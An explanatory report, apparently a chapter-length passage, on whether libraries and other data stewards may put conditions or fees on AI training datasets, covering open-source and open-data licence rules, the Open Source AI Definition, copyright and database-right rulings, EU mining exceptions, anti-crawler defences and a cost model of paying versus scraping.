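Platforms can reciprocate without paying a fee. In Open Future's *Beyond the fetish of open*, Balázs Bodó argues that platforms turned open resources into power and capital "without having to contribute back anything". Some have contributed voluntarily, for example by funding work on the Harvard books. Gifts are less reliable than fees, and the donor decides which collections to support.

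Hansen also warns that conditions would weaken libraries' position in another dispute. For years they have asked publishers not to use contracts to stop researchers from analysing books and articles by computer. Publishers could point out that libraries impose contracts of their own. A library could reply that its terms charge only large companies and do not restrict researchers, but not if those terms also prevented researchers from sharing their datasets.

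### Other ways to limit concentrated power

Competition law deals more directly with a company's power. Boyle recommends it, along with rules requiring digital services to work with competitors' services, instead of asking the open movement to solve the problem through licences. Authorities can act against an abuse of market power or block a takeover, whichever datasets the company used. But cases can take years, and even a successful one provides no money for scanning.

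Governments could also limit exclusive contracts such as Google's. COMMUNIA proposes a strict ten-year maximum, which would also apply to existing agreements. Arends and colleagues accept that a company may need a period of exclusivity to recover its investment, and suggest more public funding for digitisation so that libraries depend less on such deals.

A tax on very large companies could return some of their gain to the public without anyone having to trace which data they used. It would apply even to a company that had copied a collection years earlier, and it would still work if a dataset leaked. Libraries could then release their data to everyone. But they would have to persuade the government to spend the money on them, whereas a fee goes straight to the institution that provided the data.

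Public computing would address the shortage of computing power, which free data cannot fix. Vincent acknowledges that open data may sometimes favour companies with more computing power, and suggests that public bodies provide computing and technical support to other developers. In the example with the large firm and its rival, raising the rival's capacity from 1 to 5 after the library's release would reduce the ratio from 25:1 to 5:1. Withholding the library's data from the large firm reduced it only to 17:1. But computing is expensive, and the leading firms would keep adding more of their own.

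Public computing would also make open datasets more useful, because more developers could afford to train on them. Vincent goes further and suggests asking people to contribute data that only certain kinds of developers may use. That would be another form of conditional access, and someone would still have to decide who qualified.

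## The conflict with open-source and open-data norms

Vincent suggests allowing only certain kinds of developers to use a dataset. A dataset with this restriction cannot carry an open-source licence, however good the reason for it. The open-source movement's rules do not allow a licence to ban use by an oppressive police force, charge large companies a fee or favour poor countries.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains these rules as the Open Source Definition and approves the licences that meet them. Clause 5 forbids licences to discriminate against any person or group, and clause 6 forbids them to restrict the use of a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that the Initiative wants the widest possible range of people to contribute, and that clause 6 is mainly meant to prevent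 "license traps" that shut out commercial users. A licence may not even contain a government's export ban, although it can remind users to obey the law.

The Open Definition has the same two clauses for data. It also requires that everyone who receives a copy has the same rights "without the need to agree to any additional legal terms". Conditional access often breaks several rules at once:

| Condition | Example | Rule it breaks |
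|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial use only | CC BY-NC | No field of use may be excluded |
| Terms that depend on size, ownership or place | Meta's Llama licence, the Peer Production Licence, NOODL | No person or group may be excluded |
| A fee for commercial rights | Esethu | No royalty |
| Each user must accept a contract | The Harvard books | Rights pass on with the copy |
| No resharing | The Harvard books | Anyone may redistribute |

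The movement has these rules mainly so that anyone can build on open material without asking, nobody can lose the right to use it later, the word "open" has one meaning, and people can combine works from different sources.

### Building without asking

Erik Möller, an early Wikipedia contributor, wrote the best-known essay against the Creative Commons non-commercial licences, *The case for Free use*, which was circulating by 2005. Möller argued that people who have to ask permission usually pick something else instead. He expected non-commercial licences to hurt blogs with advertising, local newspapers and small radio stations more than large corporations. He thought the licences would also affect people in poor countries who sell photocopies or discs to those without internet access, and who may not share a language with the owner. Owners who want to know how people use a work could, he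 argued, invite them to get in touch.

Möller recommended share-alike licences as protection against exploitation, because a company that improves the work then has to share its improvements. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, replied in the organisation's December 2005 letter to supporters with the example of a band that is happy for fans to share its song but wants Sony to ask before selling it. Share-alike does not help the band, because putting an unchanged song on a CD does not create an adaptation. *Deprecating Creative Commons NC may not be a good idea* (2012), a later discussion, added that without a non-commercial option, people who dislike others profiting from their work might not use a Creative Commons licence at all.

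AI training makes Lessig's objection to share-alike more important. Chandrasekhar points out that it is legally uncertain how share-alike obligations carry over from training data to a model's outputs. A company may therefore be able to train on share-alike text without sharing anything in return.

But the band had the commercial rights to its song, so it could lose money if Sony sold the song without paying. Many stewards have no such rights in the material they hold. A library, for example, has none in a book from 1890. Hagedorn, Mietchen and colleagues (2011), in *Creative Commons licenses and the non-commercial condition*, praised people who release marketable works under non-commercial licences. They were more critical of restrictions on publicly funded research, where the extra income is tiny compared with what the public has already paid.

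A steward can reply to Möller that very few companies want a whole library collection, so very few have to ask for access. Automatic free access for small firms would reduce that number further. This is a good answer for a single dataset, but not for a developer who has to ask the stewards of thirty datasets.

### Keeping access

Nobody can withdraw an open licence from a user who keeps to its terms. A developer can therefore spend years building on a dataset without worrying that the steward will change its mind. Users can also host copies themselves if the steward runs out of money. The conditional arrangements described earlier give much less security. Harvard can change its terms at any time, and GISAID stopped updating Nextstrain's file after more than five years.

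This protection covers only the copies people already have, since the steward of an open dataset can stop publishing updates at any time. Openness also provides little security if the publisher had no right to release the material. The Pile, a large text collection used to train the Pythia models, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*.

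A steward that sets conditions on access could offer some of the same security by promising never to tighten the terms on a version it has already released. Users would still need permission to share copies in order to keep the dataset available after the steward is gone.

Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. The University of California, Berkeley, released an electronic design program under a licence that banned the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, people who had built on the program still had to include the ban in their own versions.

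Möller made a similar point about non-commercial licences. If an author publishes a work in 2010 and dies in 2030, the restriction lasts until 2100. Changing it may be impossible if many contributors all have to agree. Möller suggested that authors who insist on the restriction should let it expire after a fixed time, such as five years. This would also suit a library that wants to recover its scanning costs. An expiry date in the terms would give users more security than Harvard's public statements that its conditions are temporary.

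### What the word "open" tells a user

A programmer who sees an approved open-source licence knows, without reading it, that a company may use the program. Creative Commons offers both open and non-commercial licences, so people cannot tell from the Creative Commons name alone whether a company may use the work.

Erik Möller and Benjamin Mako Hill wrote the Definition of Free Cultural Works in 2006 to distinguish free licences from non-free ones. *Does NC lock down content?*, which defends non-commercial clauses, attributes much of the opposition to people from the free-software movement, where such clauses are unacceptable.

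By 2012 several groups, including the Open Knowledge Foundation and Students for Free Culture, wanted Creative Commons to retire or change its more restrictive licences. Creative Commons (2012) acknowledged that four of its six licences were "non-free" and pointed out that it had added a seal to the other two. It also considered renaming the NonCommercial condition "Commercial Rights Reserved" so that fewer people would choose it by mistake, but the name has not changed.

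A steward can meet this objection by not calling its data open. The Open Definition defines what "open" means, but not whether every dataset should be open. Confusion arises mostly when a dataset is labelled open but has restrictive terms, as with the Luhya recordings on Mozilla Data Collective.

Some activists have objected to the licences themselves as well as the label. Richard Stallman, who started the free-software movement, asked Creative Commons to drop or disown its Developing Nations licence because it denied people in rich countries even the right to copy a work. Lessig replied in the same 2005 letter that different fields need different freedoms. Architects, for example, were using the licence to share designs for low-cost housing with people in poor countries without also sharing them with direct competitors. Those designs might otherwise have stayed private. Stallman's objection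 would also apply to NOODL.

### Why some datasets cannot be merged

Suppose a botanist has 10,000 plant descriptions from Wikipedia, under CC BY-SA, and 2,000 from a museum, under CC BY-NC. The botanist rewrites overlapping entries as one text per species and wants to publish the result free of charge.

Wikipedia's licence requires the adapted text to carry CC BY-SA or a compatible licence, which would let anyone sell it, but the museum has not given the botanist the right to let others sell its descriptions. Choosing CC BY-NC instead would add a restriction that Wikipedia's licence forbids. No licence satisfies both sets of terms, so the botanist cannot lawfully publish the merged text without extra permission, even though nobody involved wants to earn money.

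| Licences of the two datasets | Possible licence for the adapted dataset |
|---|---|
| CC BY and CC BY-SA | CC BY-SA |
| CC BY and CC BY-NC | CC BY-NC |
| CC BY-NC and CC BY-NC-SA | CC BY-NC-SA |
| CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC | None |
| CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA | None |

Hagedorn and colleagues wrote their paper partly because of a licensing conflict they had seen in ViBRANT, an EU project for sharing research on species. The project used three publishing platforms and recommended CC BY-NC-SA on one, CC BY-SA on another and CC BY on the third, so researchers could not freely combine material from all of them. ViBRANT planned to make CC BY the default for new content on the platform that had used CC BY-NC-SA.

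The problem also affects Wikipedia, Wikimedia Commons and OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. All three have decided against non-commercial licences. A museum that puts its photographs online under CC BY-NC therefore keeps them out of Wikimedia Commons, even if it would welcome their use in an encyclopedia. Hagedorn and colleagues cite a check that found non-commercial terms on 76% of nearly 95,000 Creative Commons images in a Flickr group that supplied the Encyclopedia of Life, an online catalogue of species.

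Lessig accepted that Möller was "absolutely right" about this problem. Two different share-alike licences can also be incompatible, but Lessig acknowledged that making such licences compatible would not remove the conflict with non-commercial terms.

#### Collections and private copies

The botanist could avoid the conflict by keeping the descriptions separate. Under Creative Commons licences, a collection can contain works with different terms if each work remains distinct and has its own label. Hagedorn and colleagues give the example of a web page of images, with the creator and licence named beside each one.

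A collection of training texts is often more like that web page than the botanist's rewritten descriptions, because each book or article can remain a separate document with its own licence. The incompatibility is therefore a bigger problem for encyclopedias, maps and databases with merged entries than for many training sets. But the Harvard terms are stricter than CC BY-NC because they prohibit resharing, which prevents people from publishing even a carefully labelled collection.

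Share-alike obligations also apply only when someone shares the adapted work. A company can merge datasets privately and train a model on them without having to choose a licence for the combined data. The non-commercial condition may still stop the company, unless a copyright exception covers the training. But the conflict between the two licences affects only people who want to publish the merged data, including most of the researchers and volunteers whom conditional access is meant to favour.

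### Training data in the Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, anyone must be able to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. Its developer must release the model's weights and all the code used to prepare the data, train the model and run it.

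The rules for training data are looser. The developer must provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes a full description of the data, its source, and how the developer selected and processed it. The developer must also list the data others can get, including data they have to pay for.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. The first three examples below come from Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*:

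| Class | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | OpenStreetMap | Share the data |
| Public, but not necessarily free to reshare | Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages | Say where to get it |
| Obtainable, perhaps for a fee | ImageNet, an image collection | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable | Patients' medical records | Describe it in detail |

The Initiative compares obtainable data to a part that people have to buy when they build an open hardware design.

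#### Why critics wanted the data itself

Many critics thought a model should not count as open source unless its developer releases the training data. In a forum discussion, *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, one participant argued that the Definition should require the data because studying a system is one of the four freedoms, and the Initiative had already conceded that people need the data to do so. The participant added that many changes to a model require changing its training data. For instance, someone who wants to remove a biased source and retrain the model needs the other sources.

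Tarkowski reports two further arguments. One is that outsiders need the data to audit a model or check its developer's results. The other comes from critics of looser rules, who fear "open washing", in which a company gets a reputation for being open while keeping its most valuable material private.

The Open Source Initiative answered that people who adapt an existing model do not necessarily need its original training data. It also argued that requiring full release would restrict open-source AI to a "tiny" niche, since hospitals cannot publish patient records. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* adds that EU law lets developers train on some copyrighted works but not redistribute them. A full-release requirement could also make the same model open source in one country and not in another. The Initiative thought the Pile dataset, for example, was probably legal to share in Japan, but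 was less sure about other places.

The claim about a tiny niche has looked weaker since the release of the Common Pile and Common Corpus. It is still reasonable for medical AI and for models that need far more text than those collections contain.

Other commentators thought the rules were already demanding. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, written by lawyers, called the disclosure requirement "rather expansive" because it has no exception for trade secrets. In another forum discussion, *Training data access*, a developer estimated that requiring fully open data would exclude probably 99% of existing models, but thought that letting developers hide their data would be a "historical mistake". The developer gave the example of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model. Its training data, ImageNet, is available only for academic use, to people who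 apply or sign an agreement, yet researchers find the model easy to study and reproduce.

#### Whether the Definition has changed

The Initiative has not revised the Definition. The website that published the Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December still listed version 1.0. A first meeting to examine the Definition's effects and practical use took place in North Carolina in October, and the Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) says more will follow.

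In May 2026, digital ministers from the G7 group of large economies approved a common vocabulary for open AI with stricter wording, to which the Initiative contributed. According to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), the G7's "open source AI" category lets developers withhold training data only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and requires them to provide information about whatever is missing.

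### Can a model trained on conditional data be open source?

Under version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, a model trained on a conditional dataset can qualify as open source. The dataset counts as obtainable data, so the developer has to describe it and say where others can apply for it. The model, its code and the information about the data must still be open.

A developer would need the Harvard books to rebuild TypewriterLM, the model of pre-1913 English. A university researcher can download them, but a company might not get them at all. The Initiative says open source should give everyone "the same rights and ability to fork as the original developers", where forking means making one's own version. Data with conditional access can satisfy the Definition's rules without achieving this aim, because a person's ability to rebuild the model depends on who they are.

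A dataset's terms may also restrict the models trained on it. Suppose a researcher promises to use a dataset only for non-commercial purposes, trains a model on it and wants to release the model under an open licence. That licence would let companies sell products based on the model. If the steward's contract forbids this, the model cannot be open source, however much the researcher discloses. When the Initiative tested a draft of the Definition, two well-documented models, BLOOM and StarCoder, failed because their own licences restricted how people could use them.

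If a steward extends its conditions to models trained on its data, the researchers it meant to help cannot release open-source models. A steward that wants to support open-source AI should therefore state that the conditions do not apply to models. This weakens its bargaining position, because a large company could use a university's finished model instead of paying for the data. But large companies that want to train their own models would still need the data, so the steward would not necessarily lose all its paying customers.

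The answer would be less certain under the G7 wording. A researcher who has accepted a no-resharing condition cannot lawfully publish the dataset, but the researcher chose to accept that condition and the steward could lift it at any time. It is unclear whether such a restriction counts as a legal impossibility. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades AI models by how much their developers release, is clearer. Only the highest of its three classes requires open datasets, so a model trained on conditional data can qualify only for the lower two.

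### Conditions gain support within the movement

In January 2025, three months after releasing the Definition, the Open Source Initiative published Tarkowski's paper jointly with Open Future. The paper grew out of a workshop in Paris with people from Creative Commons, the Open Knowledge Foundation, Mozilla and EleutherAI, among others. It proposed that open-source AI developers move from "open data" to the broader idea of "data commons", in which a community manages shared data under rules that may set conditions on access.

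Tarkowski still describes open data as the optimum, but places it at one end of a spectrum. He wants stewards to ask how to share as much data as possible under the necessary restrictions, not only whether a dataset can be open. He lists reciprocity as one possible condition. This was a considerable change for an organisation whose best-known rules forbid discrimination between users. Baack and colleagues, who support open data, had already endorsed reciprocity as an aim, but they still defined an openly licensed dataset as one that anyone can use for any purpose.

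The paper did not change the rules for software or finished models, which must still be free for everyone. It recommended conditions only where open sharing is "not desirable or attainable". A library can legally release public-domain books to everyone, so to rely on the paper it would have to explain why open release is undesirable. Tarkowski acknowledges that only a fine line separates gated sharing from private ownership, that few data commons have worked in practice, and that it remains unclear how far sharing can be meaningful while access is gated.

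Creative Commons is taking a similar approach with CC Signals, a set of standard conditions it is developing for the use of shared collections in AI. It describes CC Signals as a middle path between a free-for-all and closing collections. It is exploring how to make the conditions legally binding through contracts and copyright, and promises to protect uses in the public interest. Standard conditions, like its older licences, would spare users from reading a different contract for every collection. But data will not meet the Open Definition if its binding conditions treat some users or purposes differently.

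#### The libraries' own campaign

Dave Hansen has warned that access conditions would undermine the libraries' campaign against publishers' contracts. That campaign rests on the principle that a contract should not take away a freedom that copyright law allows.

A library that puts contractual conditions on out-of-copyright books seems to have an even weaker case than a publisher, which often owns rights in the material. If the library answers that it charges only large companies, it is relying on a different principle, that a contract may restrict lawful uses if those who bear the burden can afford it. Publishers could defend their restrictions on AI companies in the same way.

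The library's position would be more consistent if its conditions applied only to work it had added. A ban on redistributing the text itself would restrict the public-domain works as well as the library's service.

### Open content and paid services

Some supporters of openness accept charges for a service as long as the content stays open. Open-source rules govern what people may do with a copy, not what they pay for help, speed or convenience. A steward can therefore charge a large company for fast delivery and give a university the same service free, provided both have the same rights to the data and nobody needs the service to get a complete copy. A licence whose terms depend on who the user is remains incompatible with open data.

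Businesses have long sold services around open content. Möller describes how the German company Directmedia sold Wikipedia on DVD, adding software for reading the articles offline and working with volunteers to leave out unfinished ones. The company gave a substantial share of the profits to the Wikimedia Foundation and donated 10,000 reproductions of public-domain paintings to Wikimedia Commons. The owner of Answers.com, a commercial site that copied Wikipedia, paid for one of the foundation's developers. The licence required none of these contributions. The foundation itself also sells a service around Wikipedia's content, Wikimedia Enterprise.

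This approach keeps all four advantages of open licences: people can build on the data without asking permission, keep what they have, rely on the label and combine the data with other open works. But it does not guarantee income, because customers can leave when the free copy is good enough for them, and a competitor can sell the same content. It also lets large companies use the data, so it does little for supporters of conditional access whose main aim is to limit those companies' power.

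The distinction is hardest to apply to a prepared dataset. Paul Keller treats the preparation as a service that a large company can reasonably pay for. But when a library corrects scanning errors, removes duplicates and adds dates, it also creates new content that others may want to copy and improve. The library could publish the page images and uncorrected text as open data and sell the corrected version. If it let customers share that version, the first buyer could give it to everyone else. If the library banned sharing, the corrected version would not be open, but anyone could still make their own from the free images and text.

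## Whether the conditions can be enforced

A ban on sharing a corrected text protects a library's income only if companies obey it. Suppose a European library has corrected the text of 100,000 out-of-copyright books. Anyone can read the books one at a time on its website, and researchers can download the whole corpus free, but a large company has to pay €300,000. Three companies ignore these terms. One accepts the researchers' agreement and then uses the corpus in a commercial product. A second gets the files from a researcher. A third crawls the public pages and assembles its own copy.

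| What the library can rely on | Company that broke its agreement | Company with a leaked copy | Company that crawled the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the old texts | No | No | No |
| Copyright in the library's own notes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| EU database right | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Contract | Yes | No | Doubtful |
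| Technical limits | Prevent later downloads | No effect | Slow the crawler down |

### Copyright and the American rulings

Copyright does not cover facts, such as the year a book was published, or works whose term of protection has expired. Scanning a page and correcting misread letters usually creates no new copyright, because it takes effort but little creative choice. The library therefore has copyright only in what its staff wrote, such as summaries and introductions.

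An American appeal court made a similar distinction in September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material that included headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A headnote is an editor's summary of one point in a court opinion. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit found copyright in the headnotes, though nobody can own the opinions themselves. The court rejected Ross's fair-use defence because Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw.

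By that reasoning, a company that trained a rival catalogue on the library's summaries could be liable. A company that trained a general chatbot on them would have a better defence, and it could avoid the question of liability by deleting the summaries and keeping the books.

The ruling may not stand. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

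The court also stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. The best-known rulings on generative AI, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both favoured the developers on training. In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that the judge found this use "highly transformative" (very different in purpose from the original) and ruled for Meta because the authors had no evidence of harm to the market for their books.

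Neither ruling settles the matter. Each depended on its own facts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs have asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that a New York judge will soon consider the same question in a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft and has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in those cases.

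One dispute in the New York case is whether licensing deals prove there is a market that unlicensed training harms. This matters to any steward who sells access to copyrighted material, because if courts accept this argument, each new deal weakens the next company's fair-use defence. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the Third Circuit has already ruled out fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging, but that seems to overstate a decision about a competing product. By contrast, the law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licences bought for access or to avoid litigation "do not establish a broader market".

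A company needs no fair-use defence to copy a work that is out of copyright, so a library with a novel from 1890 would not benefit even if publishers won completely on fair use.

### The database right

The EU database right could apply to all three companies. It protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a collection, normally for 15 years, even if the contents are not in copyright. The owner can act against anyone who extracts a substantial part, including people who never saw the terms. The right also covers repeated and systematic extraction of small parts, which could include a crawler copying the public pages one by one.

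Only database makers based in Europe have the EU database right, so Harvard cannot use it. American law has no equivalent. European public bodies can hold the right, but they may not use it to restrict re-use beyond what the Open Data Directive allows.

Paul Keller acknowledges in his paper for Open Future that the database right is one of the few legal tools that heritage institutions can use directly. His objection to using it on public-domain works is strongest when a library wants to stop people from copying its public pages, because the library would then control the old texts themselves. The objection is weaker when the library acts only against a company with a leaked copy of the corrected file, because everyone could still read and copy the books on the website.

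Keller's model gives up the database right altogether, so the library has almost no legal claim over a leak and has to rely on contracts and technical limits instead.

### Contracts over data that nobody owns

In Europe, a contract can restrict the use of data even if the steward has no copyright or database right in it. PR Aviation, a Dutch company, ran a website that compared the prices of low-cost flights and took some of its data from Ryanair's site. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Database Directive did not prevent Ryanair from imposing these terms on a database the directive did not protect. National contract law could still limit such terms.

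A steward with fewer rights over a database can sometimes impose stricter terms on its users. The EU Database Directive gives lawful users of a protected database some freedoms that no contract can remove, such as extracting insubstantial parts of it, but it does not give those freedoms to users of an unprotected database.

The European library therefore has a good claim against the company that accepted its agreement and broke it. The published fee would also help the library prove its loss, because the library could claim the €300,000 the company should have paid. Harvard's terms contain no price, so Harvard would have to estimate what a company would have agreed to pay.

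The company with the leaked copy has made no promise to the library. The library might have a claim against the company if it could prove that the company had encouraged the researcher to break the agreement. Otherwise the library could sue only the researcher, who probably could not pay €300,000.

American courts disagree about whether a steward can enforce a contract over material it does not own. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) concerned a directory of telephone listings that ProCD sold to consumers for less than it charged businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence that came with the discs, even though it assumed that nobody had copyright in the listings. It added that the licence would not bind someone who found a copy on the street.

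*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) had the opposite outcome. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, although X's terms banned scraping. William Alsup, the federal judge in California who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed X's lawsuit. The posts mostly belonged to X's users, and X had only a licence to use them. Alsup ruled that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the federal one. X's claims about access to its servers failed because X had not described any real damage.

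A library with public-domain books owns even less of its content than X does, so its terms are vulnerable to Alsup's reasoning. But Bright Data took posts from public pages, while Harvard gives people a file after they log in and accept an agreement. *ProCD* is closer to Harvard's arrangement. *Bright Data* is more relevant to the company that crawled the library's website, especially if the terms were available only through a link at the bottom of the page.

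In his essay for Authors Alliance, Hansen doubts that website terms are enforceable. He has the same doubt about claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against bypassing technical protection. The act protects measures that control access to copyrighted works, so it offers little help to a collection of old books unless the collection also contains newer material.

Laws against computer misuse may apply whether or not anyone owns the text. In Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director*, the lawyer Kendra Albert explains that companies first used the American anti-hacking law against scrapers by arguing that breaking a site's terms was unauthorised access. Courts now also have to decide how to treat scrapers that ignore technical restrictions or requests not to crawl. Albert notes that courts often pay little attention to why somebody was scraping, so a ruling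 against an AI company could also affect an archive.

### What the European mining exceptions allow

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. Both apply to copyright and the database right, and both require lawful access.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
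| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No | Yes, in a machine-readable form for online material |
| Can a contract override it? | No | Yes |

Under Article 3, a university that has lawful access to a collection of newspapers can analyse them even if its subscription contract forbids mining. The exception does not oblige the publisher to give the university access, and it does not let the university publish the newspapers as a dataset. A library's no-resharing condition can therefore remain enforceable under Article 3.

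Researchers may have less protection when mining public-domain books. If neither copyright nor the database right covers the library's corpus, the exception in Article 3 does not apply. A ban on mining might then be more enforceable against a university than a similar ban covering copyrighted newspapers. This would be the same odd result as in *Ryanair*, though no court seems to have ruled on it. A library that wants to help researchers can avoid the problem by permitting mining in its terms.

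#### The photographer and the image dataset

The best-known European case on these exceptions concerns LAION, a German non-profit organisation that published a dataset of web addresses and descriptions for almost six billion images. The dataset does not contain the images themselves, but LAION had to download each one to check that it matched its description. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION because in 2021 it had downloaded one of his pictures from the website of an agency whose terms banned bots.

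The Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION in December 2025. It held that the mining exceptions covered the download and that the agency's ban, written in ordinary language, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. A rightholder who relies on a sentence in its written terms could lose for the same reason, at least over older downloads.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal in September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one image with one description was not mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of mining. The court may refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which would delay the outcome.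 Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the German court's decision.

#### Google and the Hungarian publisher

The Court of Justice also has its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company accuses Google of training its Gemini models on articles from the publisher's websites and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. In November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, gave the opinion that the court should not answer the questions about training, partly because there is no evidence that Google trained on these articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

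Szpunar discussed training anyway and, according to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026), concluded that Article 4 generally covers it. He also thought it matters how a chatbot obtains an article, and that bypassing a paywall or a block on scraping counts against the developer. A technical barrier could therefore strengthen a publisher's legal position even if it does not keep every crawler out. The judges do not have to follow his opinion, and it concerns protected news articles, not public-domain books.

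It is also unclear whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. Szpunar (2026) devotes a separate part of his analysis to this question in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. Keller considers this uncertainty one of the main reasons opt-outs have had little practical effect. He advises institutions to assume that AI developers will train on everything the institutions put online, including material they published in the past.

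### How well technical limits hold

Requiring a login to download a bulk file is fairly effective, because a company without an approved account has to find somebody who will share a copy. Public pages are much harder to protect, because a library has to admit human visitors it doesn't know while blocking programs that may look like them.

Librarians at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill have described how difficult it is to block crawlers, in an account Hansen summarises for Authors Alliance. The librarians began by blocking individual programs and limiting the number of requests, then added commercial firewalls and finally a check that runs in each visitor's browser. The crawlers adapted at every stage. Duke University's libraries introduced a similar check, which makes a visitor's computer do a small calculation before it can load a page.

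Keller mentions Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and Anubis, a free program that institutions can run themselves. He calls the effectiveness of such tools "unproven", especially against crawlers disguised as ordinary visitors. Hansen agrees that the defences are incomplete but supports them because they treat all users alike and keep the site available to readers.

Such defences help even if they only make crawling slower than buying the corpus. How much they help depends on the size of the collection. A limit of one book every ten seconds would hold up a crawler for months at Harvard, but for less than 12 days at the European library. A limit of one book a minute would hold it up for about ten weeks at the European library, but would slow down honest users too.

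A library may never find out that a company has used its corpus. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary need not identify every source. Evidence that a model was trained on an old novel doesn't show that the text came from the library, since other libraries and websites have the same novel. Unusual scanning errors could show which copy a developer used, but the European library has spent money removing them. It could add a few invented entries as traps, as some map makers have done with invented streets, but many librarians would dislike putting false information in a scholarly collection.

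### Prices that a crawler can read

A different approach is to publish machine-readable terms and hope that crawler operators pay. For decades, websites have used a file called robots.txt to list the pages crawlers should avoid. Following it is voluntary, and the file was not designed to distinguish AI training from other uses.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), whose first full version appeared in December 2025, is a standard format for detailed licensing terms. A site owner can state that a use is free, requires credit or costs money. A charge can apply, for example, each time a crawler fetches a page or an AI system uses the page in an answer. The terms can differ for commercial and educational users, so site owners can use RSL to set conditional access. Another option, developed with Creative Commons, lets them ask for a contribution instead of setting a price.

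More than 1,500 organisations supported RSL by the time that version appeared. TollBit, a company that charges AI crawlers on behalf of websites, had more than 4,000 publishers, and Cloudflare managed robots.txt files for over 3.8 million web domains by April 2026. These figures don't measure how many AI companies pay. When RSL's founders announced the project in September 2025, no major AI developer had promised to follow it.

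A crawler can ignore a price listed in a file and take the page for free. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service, which Keller describes as experimental, charges a price and blocks crawlers that do not pay it. The block works only if Cloudflare recognises the crawler. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a way to prove who runs a bot and on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI use.

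For a library with public-domain texts, RSL has the same weakness as terms on a website. The library can announce a price, but it may have no copyright to support a claim against a company that ignores the price. RSL also charges for pages, whereas Keller wants the pages to stay free, with a fee only for the bulk file.

### Do only honest users comply?

Hansen predicts that "good actors, like academic researchers", will avoid restricted collections because they respect rules, while "bad actors will continue undeterred". Enforcement depends on how much a library will spend pursuing violators, which he expects to be "not much". Keller expects companies to use a good bulk service because it is more efficient than scraping.

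A simple calculation shows when each of them would be right. A company that thinks only about money will pay a fee *F* if

*F* ≤ *C* + *D* + *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of collecting and cleaning the texts itself, *D* is what it loses through delay or poorer quality, *p* is the chance that the library brings a successful claim, and *L* is what that claim would cost the company.

Suppose that a company could crawl and clean the library's books for €80,000, that the result would be worth €70,000 less to it than the library's own dataset, and that it would have a 5% chance of losing €2 million in court. The expected legal cost is €100,000, which brings the total cost of crawling to €250,000, so the company would refuse to pay the library €300,000. If the library has no legal claim over crawling, the most it can charge is €150,000. A leaked copy would save the company most of that €150,000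 too, so only concern for its reputation or doubts about the file's quality might persuade it to pay.

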